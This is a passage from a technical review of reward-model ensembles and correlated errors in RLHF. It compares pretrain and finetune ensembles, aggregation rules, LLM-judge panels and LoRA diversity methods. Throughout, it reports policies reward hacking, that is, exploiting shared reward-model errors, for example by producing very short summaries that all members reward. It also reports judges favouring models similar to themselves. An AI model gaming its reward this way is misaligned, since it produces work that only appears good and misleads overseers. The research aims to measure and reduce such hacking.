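Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, T5-XXL, to evaluate the results. On held-out comparisons of summaries, it was right 79.5% of the time, against 71.4% for the average 3-billion-parameter ensemble member. On assistant replies it was only slightly better, at 71.5% against 69.2%. Because it was trained on the same comparisons as the members, it could also share their errors. They therefore also prompted PaLM-2-Large, which had not been trained on those comparisons, to pick the better of two responses.

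The 25 models' accuracy on held-out data varied little within each task and size, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their differences appeared only when they were used to choose among a policy's responses.

### How much the members repeat one another

When two 220-million-parameter reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 58.9% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 30.3% of the time if they didn't. For 3-billion-parameter models, the rates were 43.3% and 26.2%. Finetune ensembles, whose members share a pretraining run, became less redundant as the models grew, while pretrain ensembles changed little.

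Another set of figures comes closer to measuring shared error. One model selected the summary it scored highest out of 64, and the other models then scored that summary. At 3 billion parameters, the selecting model gave its selections an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a summary picked at random. Models from the same pretraining run gave those selections 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. The selecting model's score is high partly because of its own error, and other models score the summary lower to the extent that they don't share that error.

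The choosing model's score rose by 2.21, while scores from other models in the same run rose by 1.96 and scores from models in other runs rose by 1.68. If the scores are roughly normal, dividing each of these smaller rises by 2.21 estimates the correlation with the choosing model's score, which gives about 0.89 for the same run and 0.76 for other runs. Converting these into error correlations requires knowing how much of the score variance comes from quality, which nobody measured. If quality accounted for half, the error correlations would be about 0.77 and 0.52. Five models from the same run would then be worth about 1.2 independent ones, and five from different runs about 1.6.

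We can predict how the two kinds of ensemble compare without knowing quality's share, $s$. Averaging removes error variance in proportion to $1-\rho$, which equals $(1-r)/(1-s)$, where $r$ is the score correlation. Both kinds of ensemble have the same $s$, so it cancels in the ratio. The favourites lost 0.53 points with models from other runs and 0.25 with models from the same run, so the pretrain ensemble should remove about 2.1 times as much error variance as the finetune ensemble. Quality should improve in roughly the same ratio.

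### Gains in best-of-n

When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's summary on 85.3% of prompts. Choosing by the mean score of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% for finetune ensembles and 90.0% for pretrain ensembles.

Eisenstein and colleagues don't compare these gains with the variance formula, but their published figures make the comparison possible. In the table, the drop is how much lower other models scored the response that one model scored highest, and the gain is how much the ensemble improved the T5-XXL score over a single reward model. Each summary is the best of 64 candidates, and each assistant reply is the best of 32.

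| Task and size | Drop, same run | Drop, other runs | Ratio of drops | Gain, finetune ensemble | Gain, pretrain ensemble | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 0.08 | 0.28 | 3.7 | 0.024 | 0.114 | 4.8 |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.16 | 0.56 | 3.4 | 0.062 | 0.269 | 4.3 |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.25 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.110 | 0.246 | 2.2 |
| Assistant, 220M | 0.13 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 2.6 |
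| Assistant, 770M | 0.16 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 2.4 |
| Assistant, 3B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 0.073 | 0.121 | 1.7 |

The pretrain ensemble gained more in all six settings, and the two ratios are close in most of them. This is good evidence that the arithmetic of averaging holds for real reward models, but weaker evidence about true quality, because T5-XXL may share the ensemble members' errors.

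The results were partly different with PaLM-2-Large, which is less exposed to this problem. Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles at choosing summaries, but the two did not differ significantly on assistant replies.

The pretrain ensemble also uses more parameters than a single larger model that performs about as well. Its five 770-million-parameter models, each from a separate pretraining run, have 3.85 billion parameters in total and won on 85.0% of prompts, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model.

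### What happened under RLHF

Best-of-64 keeps the policy close to its starting point, and results kept improving with more candidates. RLHF moves the policy much further, so it is the harder test. If the T5-XXL score falls when the KL penalty weakens, the policy has begun to exploit errors. The table shows this score at the two weakest penalties that Eisenstein and colleagues tested in each setting, again using the mean to combine the reward models.

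| Task and size | KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 0.03 → 0.01 | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.03 → 0.01 | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.03 → 0.01 | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |
| Assistant, 220M | 0.05 → 0.025 | 1.03 → −0.35 | 1.50 → 0.04 | 1.75 → 1.22 |
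| Assistant, 770M | 0.05 → 0.025 | 1.83 → 1.51 | 2.09 → 2.20 | 2.10 → 2.29 |
| Assistant, 3B | 0.025 → 0.01 | 2.32 → 2.25 | 2.48 → 2.56 | 2.55 → 2.65 |

The score fell in five of the six settings with single reward models, in three with finetune ensembles and in two with pretrain ensembles. Both falls with pretrain ensembles involved the smallest models. One was less than half as large as the fall with finetune ensembles, and the other was a little over half as large. This is the most direct evidence that lower correlation makes an ensemble harder to hack.

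Summarization at 3 billion parameters is an exception. The two ensembles scored almost the same, at 2.36 and 2.37, and the finetune ensemble was slightly ahead at the stronger penalties of 0.03 and 0.1. The pretrain ensemble led by 2.43 to 2.21 with the median, the rule that Eisenstein and colleagues plot in their main comparison. These larger models may not have been under enough pressure yet, since even the single model's score was still rising. But that can't fully explain the result, because both ensembles scored more than 0.6 above the single model, so there was plenty of error to remove. The same penalty can also leave two policies at different distances from the start, so a comparison at equal penalties isn't exactly like for like.

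On the news summaries, ensembles improved only slightly on single models, and the kind of ensemble made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model there rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

In PaLM-2-Large's evaluations, pretrain ensembles had equal or better win rates at smaller distances from the starting policy, with the clearest advantage on assistant replies. These evaluations also showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's, with win rates falling as the policy moved further away. The scores in the table therefore probably understate the hacking.

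During RLHF, the rank correlation of scores for summaries was substantially lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those from the same run. It also fell as training progressed, but that doesn't show that the errors became more independent, because score correlation also falls when the policy's responses become more similar in quality.

Score correlation doesn't always fall during training, either. *DRT* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and video, had GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash rescore answers that a policy gave at the start, middle and end of 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Their scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.95 with those of the Qwen model that supplied the reward. When each score was measured relative to those of other answers to the same question, the correlation was still 0.88 to 0.90. *DRT* takes this as a sign that the reward is robust,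 but agreement alone can't establish that.

### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Coste and colleagues obtained large gains from ensembles whose members all started from one pretrained model. They used Gao and colleagues' synthetic set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelling pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people.

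Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, used for best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, reached a final gold score about 30% higher than a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the ensembles' choices beat those of single reward models on about 58% of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the win rate was 72% to 74%.

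The gains were probably larger with noisy labels because the noise caused members to make different errors. Every member was trained on the same wrong labels, yet their disagreement started much higher than with clean labels.

Under RLHF without a KL penalty, using the minimum of the ensemble's rewards, or their mean minus a variance penalty, reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did reduce performance. Extending training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps did not bring overoptimization back.

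Eisenstein and colleagues describe their own conclusions as more negative, and several differences in design help to explain why:

- In the synthetic set-up, the gold model both supplies the labels and measures success. If it has a bias towards long answers, the members can learn that bias without any penalty, because it counts as quality. A bias in human labels can be a real error that every member learns.
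- Randomly wrong labels are favourable to an ensemble. Human mistakes often follow patterns, and members that learn the same pattern will make the same mistake.
- Coste and colleagues followed the gold score over the course of training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at a fixed KL penalty, and they argue that a policy midway through training may not yet have the highest reward available at that distance from the start.
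- Coste and colleagues counted a gold score that stopped falling as success. Eisenstein and colleagues also inspected what the policies wrote, and found habits that all the members rewarded.

Despite their differing conclusions, both experiments found that ensembles with a shared base usually beat single reward models, and that RLHF could still exploit an ensemble when the KL penalty was too weak. But Coste and colleagues tested only one kind of ensemble and didn't report how correlated its members were, so their results don't show what lower correlation would have added. They do show that a developer who can't afford separate pretraining runs may still gain a lot from an ensemble with a shared base.

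### Audits of publicly available reward models

Both experiments used closely related reward models built for the purpose. Afrin and Shihab instead combined reward models that other developers had published: three DeBERTa models, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In their first audit, two small policies each generated up to 32 responses per prompt, and a Llama-based reward model outside the ensemble served as the anchor.

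The table gives the results for 200 test prompts with 32 responses each. Score inflation is the ensemble's score for the chosen response minus the anchor's score for it. Loss of quality is the anchor's highest score for any of the responses minus its score for the chosen one. Both pairs consist of DeBERTa models.

| Policy and ensemble | J_eff | Score inflation | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
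| SmolLM2-360M, one member | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2-360M, first pair | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| SmolLM2-360M, second pair | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.64 |
| SmolLM2-360M, four members | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, one member | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, first pair | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, second pair | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, four members | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

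Although the four members were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, they reduced score inflation by 33% with one policy and 46% with the other. They reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. With the Qwen policy, the better pair did as well as all four.

Some of this difference is expected. If quality has a variance of 1 and all the variables are normally distributed, the measured fall in error variance should reduce inflation by just under 30% and the loss of quality by just over 20%. Noise in the anchor may account for the rest. The response that the anchor ranks first is there partly because of the anchor's own error, which no ensemble can predict, so some of the measured loss would remain even if every ensemble member were perfect. Whatever the cause, a large fall in score inflation is not a reliable sign that the chosen responses have improved as much.

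This audit can't separate the effect of correlation from the effect of which models are in the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab tested one ensemble of each composition, and the four-member ensemble differs from the single DeBERTa model in size, model family, accuracy and correlation. For this reason, they call the trends descriptive and withdrew an earlier claim about mixing model families.

The second audit fixes several of these problems. It tested all 31 ensembles that can be formed from five reward models, including single models, and averaged the results for each ensemble size. The task was GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong, so measuring quality didn't require a learned anchor. On 120 test problems with 32 candidate answers each, the full ensemble chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with about 7.2% for the average single model. The 95% interval for the improvement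 is 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points. The reduction in score inflation was much clearer, at 0.107 with an interval of 0.080 to 0.139.

The improvement in quality is small, but the policy was too weak to allow a much larger one. The policy, SmolLM2-360M, got only 3% of its answers right, and perfect selection would have succeeded on only about 37% of the test problems. A stronger policy or a task without exact answers could give a different result. The published comparison groups ensembles by size rather than by correlation, so it shows that combining reward models helps a little, but not whether the less correlated ensembles helped more.

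### Which aggregation rule worked best

The three groups disagree about cautious rules for combining reward models. With 3-billion-parameter members from separate pretraining runs, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was best for choosing among 64 summaries, with a T5-XXL score of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the mean minus the standard deviation, 0.76 for the median and 0.74 for the minimum. With 220-million-parameter members, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean.

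Coste and colleagues found stronger evidence for conservative combining rules, such as taking the minimum or penalizing variance, in RLHF with noisy labels. With ensemble members of 7 million parameters, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on single reward models 50.8% of the time, little better than chance. The minimum raised the win rate to 57.9% and the variance penalty raised it to 59.0%. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the win rate was 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty. Results were closer in best-of-n. At 44 million parameters, all three rules had win rates between 57.8% and 58.3%, although the gold score declined at large n only for the mean.

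Disagreement within the ensemble suggests why a cautious rule, such as a variance penalty, can help. When the policy optimized the mean score of members trained on noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times during RLHF. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Without the penalty, the policy was finding responses that some members overrated and others didn't, and a cautious rule can lower the scores of such responses. These responses are more common when members are small and labels are noisy.

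Larger models don't make either aggregation rule clearly better, and the higher-scoring rule can change under RLHF. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summary task, pretrain ensembles at the largest size and weakest KL penalty scored 2.40 with the mean minus the standard deviation and 2.37 with the mean. On assistant replies with the smallest models, the scores were 0.64 and 1.22, respectively.

Afrin and Shihab compared six options on GSM8K with the full set of five members:

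| Rule | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single member, chosen on other data | 9 |
| CARE, which models confounders that judges share | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariances | 13 |

A difference of one problem is too small to show which rule is better, and none of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable. The options did differ in score inflation, with the best single member inflating its chosen score by 0.104 more than the mean did. Covariance-based weighting was the only alternative that did no worse than the mean on this measure. The mean is a sensible default for a developer with reasonably large members and no sign of runaway disagreement. Noisy training data and long RLHF runs strengthen the case for a penalty.

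### From two levels of diversity to a curve

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two levels of diversity in each setting, which is enough to show whether robustness improves as the error correlation falls, but not whether it improves steadily. It might change little until the correlation drops below some threshold. The six settings in the best-of-n table add more points, but they also differ in task and in the accuracy of the members. All the pretrain ensembles at a given size also rely on the same five pretraining runs, so one unusual run could influence every result at that size.

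No published experiment seems to have varied the error correlation of real reward models across several levels and measured reward hacking at each. Studies that vary correlation over a range, such as those by Wang and colleagues and by Afrin and Shihab, have relied on mathematics or simulated errors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) varies the correlation between a proxy and the true reward from 0.1 to 0.9, not the correlation between ensemble members.

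*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined imperfect scorers to choose among a model's answers. Adding different reward models raised performance by 5.4% on average, while adding more scores from one reward model with reworded prompts raised it by 0.8%. For language models acting as judges, the gains were 6.1% and 1.1%. This agrees with the variance formula, since repeated scores from one model should share most of their errors. However, a new model may also help by being more accurate than the first, and choosing once among fixed answers is a milder test of resistance to reward hacking than training a policy.

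*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) applied more optimization and had less encouraging results. It trained a policy on the average judgement of four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept increasing. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but using four model families did not prevent reward hacking. Without a measured correlation, we cannot tell whether the evaluators' errors were too similar or whether the policy would have hacked a more diverse set as well.

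Choosing ensemble members for diversity has also shown no clear benefit over choosing them for performance. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an automated search to find reward functions for GSM8K. An ensemble with one function from each of five search rounds reached an F1 score of 0.795, compared with 0.789 for an ensemble of the five top-ranked functions. The first ensemble scored as low as 0.771 when the random seed changed, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Taking functions from different rounds also doesn't guarantee that their errors differ.

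*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) tracked diversity directly in a related method, where several policies pool their answers to create their own reward. Accuracy improved only marginally from two policies to four and was flat or slightly lower with eight. But part of this comparison fixed the total number of answers, so each of the eight policies contributed only two per question, which made each policy's contribution noisier.

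Panels with similar error correlations can also gain different amounts from combining their judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 language-model judges of product data, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel beat each of its members. Kohli's nine judges had a similar average correlation, but their panel did not meaningfully beat its best judge. Average correlation doesn't show how much better the best judge is than the rest.

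Plotting reward hacking against correlation for existing models would be complicated by accuracy, which tends to change along with correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges built on leading commercial models were more accurate than open-weight ones on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons, and also shared more of their errors. Commercial judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. An experimenter who picked the least correlated judges could therefore pick less accurate ones and underestimate the value of diversity.

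The grid of 25 reward models avoids this problem and could supply the missing levels. An ensemble of five could be split among pretraining runs in seven ways, from all five members sharing a run to each coming from a different one. The number of pairs that share a run would be 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0, while the members' average accuracy would stay about the same across these splits. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 pretrained models, so the experiment would need new fine-tuning and RLHF runs but no new pretraining.

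## What makes reward models redundant, and can training make them differ?

Reward models share errors for at least four reasons. They often start from the same pretrained language model, learn from the same labels and have the same architecture, and some responses are hard for any model to judge. An ensemble is less redundant when its members start from separately pretrained models. Methods that vary only the fine-tuning take less compute, but published tests of these methods seldom show whether the members' errors became less correlated.

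### Separating the sources

The clearest evidence concerns the base model, the pretrained language model from which a reward model starts. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models with the same architecture and preference data, and those from the same pretraining run shared more errors than those from different runs. Only the pretraining seed can explain that difference. The experiment doesn't show how much shared pretraining text contributes, because every run sampled from the same collection of text.

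Shared labels should also affect how similar reward models are, but their effect is harder to isolate. Random mistakes in the labels made Coste and colleagues' ensemble members differ more, whereas a habit of the labellers, such as preferring long answers, should make members more alike. To measure the effect of such habits, researchers would have to train reward models from the same base model on labels from separate groups of people and keep everything else the same.

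Architecture is easy to confuse with the base model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33%. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the resulting errors across models.

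They then used regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to the similarity of a pair. The last row follows from their coefficients and compares the pair with two models of average accuracy:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face, same wrong answer | HELM, same wrong answer | Résumés, error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | – | – |
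| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

The figure for architecture probably includes some effect of the base model. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few open models, so two models with the same architecture may also have started from the same pretrained parameters.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined models built on Mamba, which does not use the attention mechanism found in most language models. They tentatively concluded that switching to such an architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes differ.

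The last source is difficulty. If some items are hard for everyone, errors will coincide even among judges with nothing else in common. Kohli tested this on the nine language models that classified pairs of sentences, grouping the items by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed and then shuffling each model's errors within each group. Shuffling preserves a model's error rate on easy and hard items but breaks every other link between models. The mean phi fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

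How hard an item is for people explains little of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the mean phi was still about 0.30. But an item can be hard for language models without dividing people, and this test would count the resulting correlation as similarity between the models. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

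Some of the shared error looks like a common bias toward one answer. Among the items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, about half of the mistakes were answers of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of the whole dataset.

### How redundant current judges are

Language-model judges are similar to reward models, but developers prompt them to evaluate responses instead of training them on comparisons. Judges therefore share pretraining text and general fine-tuning data, but not necessarily a preference dataset. Their errors may be more or less correlated than those of reward models trained for one ensemble.

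Kohli tested the same nine judges, from seven model families, on four datasets. In the first three, the judges decide how sentences relate to each other, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses. To predict how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges were independent, Kohli estimated how often each judge gives each answer, for every combination of correct answer and difficulty level. Kohli then simulated the nine votes by drawing each one independently from these rates, and took the majority.

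| Dataset | Mean phi | J_eff | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Of the four datasets, RewardBench is the closest to what a reward model does, and the judges were most redundant on it. Changing the prompt made no useful difference. On MNLI, rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and sampling more randomly all left the mean phi between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46 and lowered the accuracy of the majority vote to 69.2%.

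Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings also resemble reward model scores in being numbers rather than verdicts. Two models of average accuracy from different companies had an error correlation of about 0.65. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. The true correlation is probably lower, since fitness for a job is subjective and noise in the human ratings counts as an error shared by all the models.

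### Different companies, similar errors

Choosing judges from different companies reduces their correlation only a little. In Kohli's panel, the OpenAI pair and the Meta pair each had a phi of 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. On RewardBench, the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was wider, at 0.11.

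Chen measured the same kind of correlation for 15 models from nine families. On a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge questions, the correlation was 0.528 within families and 0.459 across them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. Nine models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.528, and to 1.9 at 0.459.

Models from one company don't always share a base, which may explain why these gaps are small even though separate pretraining runs clearly help. A company may pretrain its large and small models separately, whereas two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model share most of their learning. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which they attribute to one model being based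 on the other.

Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that connects the two models. Before paying for a second judge, a developer would do better to measure how often its errors match the first judge's than to rely on the company name.

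### Accurate models make similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. On HELM, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the effect on shared errors was six times that of coming from the same company.

Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models give to option $o$ of a question. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average over questions of $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$, the chance that answers drawn from the two models would match. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities on the correct option, and every question has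 $m$ options, independent models would agree at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, two models that assign 70% probability to the correct answer on four-option questions would agree 52% of the time by chance. If they agree 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

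Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger for models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The trend can't come from comparing versions of one company's model, but different developers may still train on much of the same text.

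Part of the trend could come from faults in the benchmarks. If the answer key to a question is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Accurate models make fewer real errors, so these false ones make up a larger share of their total. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are more plausible than others, whereas CAPA assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong answers. Goel and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of why the trend exists.

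Because of this trend, replacing an ensemble's weak members with strong ones can raise the error correlation. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the mean phi rose from 0.39 to about 0.44 and the effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. A developer may still do better with the stronger judges, because small errors that are highly correlated can do less harm than large errors that are weakly correlated.

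Another source of shared error is a judge's similarity to the model it evaluates. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). After controlling for the evaluated models' accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model was between 0.35 and 0.65. Reward models often start from the same base model as the policy, so every member of an ensemble may accept the mistakes that the policy tends to make.

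### Why panels can succeed and fail at once

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had reported more encouraging results in *Replacing judges with juries*, where panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges across six datasets. Kohli attributes the difference to the baselines, saying that the earlier paper compares the panel with the average individual judge, while Kohli compares it with the best one.

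The nine judges on MNLI had an average accuracy of 67.5%, while their majority vote reached 72.0% and the best judge reached 71.8%. The panel was therefore 4.5 percentage points better, on average, than a judge picked at random, but in practice no better than the best judge. This makes the panel the safer choice when there is no labelled data to show which judge is best, though it may be unnecessary when there are enough labels to find out.

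Kohli also tried to improve the panel by weighting the judges differently. Weighting them by accuracy hardly changed the result. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, closed 11% of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI but did worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

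Kohli is right that no weighting scheme can extract independent information that the votes don't contain, but these results don't show that weighting can close only 11% of the gap. By the accuracies in the table, giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. The methods failed partly because they did not find those weights.

### What a lower correlation has to mean

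A method can lower the correlation between members and still make the ensemble worse. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part that all members share and a part of its own. The error correlation $\rho$ is the shared part's fraction of the variance. The table starts from a correlation of 0.5 and shows three invented changes, all of which lower it to one third:

| Change | Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of one member | ρ | Error variance of the mean of five |
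|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Members gain new errors of their own | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Shared errors become individual ones | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Some shared errors disappear | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the members are less correlated only because they are noisier, and their mean is worse than before. A researcher needs to know the accuracy of individual members, as well as the correlation of their errors, to distinguish this case from the useful ones.

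### Different bases, data and annotators

Separate pretraining runs pass this test better than any method that takes less compute. They made the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles less redundant without lowering average accuracy, but each member needs its own full pretraining run. A developer can avoid this by fine-tuning base models that different companies have published, though the results for judges suggest this would reduce correlation modestly, and the members may then differ in accuracy.

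Giving each member a different random part of the preference data is much cheaper. But every part reflects the same labellers' habits, so the error those habits cause remains. Each member also learns from fewer distinct comparisons, which adds more errors. The result probably resembles the second row of the table. Gleave and Irving varied the data in this way and still suspected that their members were too alike.

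Splitting the data by annotator could remove more of the shared error. Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, describe this option for classifiers of abusive and offensive text. Each member learns from only one annotator's labels, so members can differ wherever annotators do. The method requires a record of who gave each label, and the ensemble can't have more members than the smallest number of annotators on any one item. In a reward model ensemble, it could keep one annotator's habits from affecting every member, though habits common to all annotators would remain.

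Cui and colleagues also adjust diversity after training. They freeze the classifiers and learn a weight for each, using an objective with a term that measures how much the classifiers' predictions differ. The term can reward or penalize disagreement, and they choose between the two by testing on held-out data. Their full method reduced cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly predicted probabilities match the annotators' answers, by 40% to 78% compared with earlier methods, though several other components contributed. Because the classifiers stay frozen, the weights can favour classifiers that differ but can't change the errors each one makes.

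### LoRA ensembles with a diversity term

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the storage needed for many fine-tuned versions of one model. It freezes each large parameter matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. If $W$ is $d \times d$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, with $r$ far smaller than $d$. An ensemble then needs only one copy of the base model, plus the thin matrices for each member.

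Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave poor estimates of uncertainty, and suspected that the members were too similar. Their remedy has four steps:

1. Attach $N$ LoRA members to one frozen model, each with its own random starting values.
2. Stack the members' $A$ matrices on top of one another, which gives a matrix with $Nr$ rows.
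3. During training, reward the stacked matrix for having rows that point in different directions.
4. Use the mean of the members' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

The rank of the stacked matrix, which is its number of independent rows, would measure this diversity directly. It is hard to optimize, so Zhai and colleagues use a smooth substitute based on the matrix's singular values $a_i$, the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions:

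$$\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

For two members with one row each, identical rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) give singular values of √2 and 0 and a ratio of 1. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) give two singular values of 1 and a ratio of 1.41. Because of the denominator, making the members' parameters larger does not by itself raise the measure.

The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons, with five members in each ensemble:

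| Base model and task | One fully fine-tuned model | LoRA ensemble | LoRA ensemble with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, summaries | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama2-7B, assistant replies | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The diversity term added one percentage point on assistant replies and nothing on summaries. The ensemble trained 4.53% as many parameters as full fine-tuning with OPT and 1.25% as many with Llama2, though computing singular values takes extra time.

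The diversity term had a clearer effect on disagreement. As the policy moved away from its starting point, disagreement in the ordinary ensemble rose sharply early on, so it could hardly be used to distinguish good new responses from the products of overoptimization. With the diversity term, disagreement grew gradually. But a policy that optimized the mean of the diverse ensemble still overoptimized it. Overoptimization disappeared only when Zhai and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

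These results don't show that the members' errors became less correlated, because Zhai and colleagues report neither the correlation between members nor the accuracy of individual members. The diversity term acts on parameters, and members with very different parameters can still make the same mistake. For instance, response length may be readable from many directions in the model's internal representation, so each member could reward length using a different direction. The main training objective also depends only on the mean score, so individual members could become less accurate as long as their mean does not.

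### Several heads on one backbone

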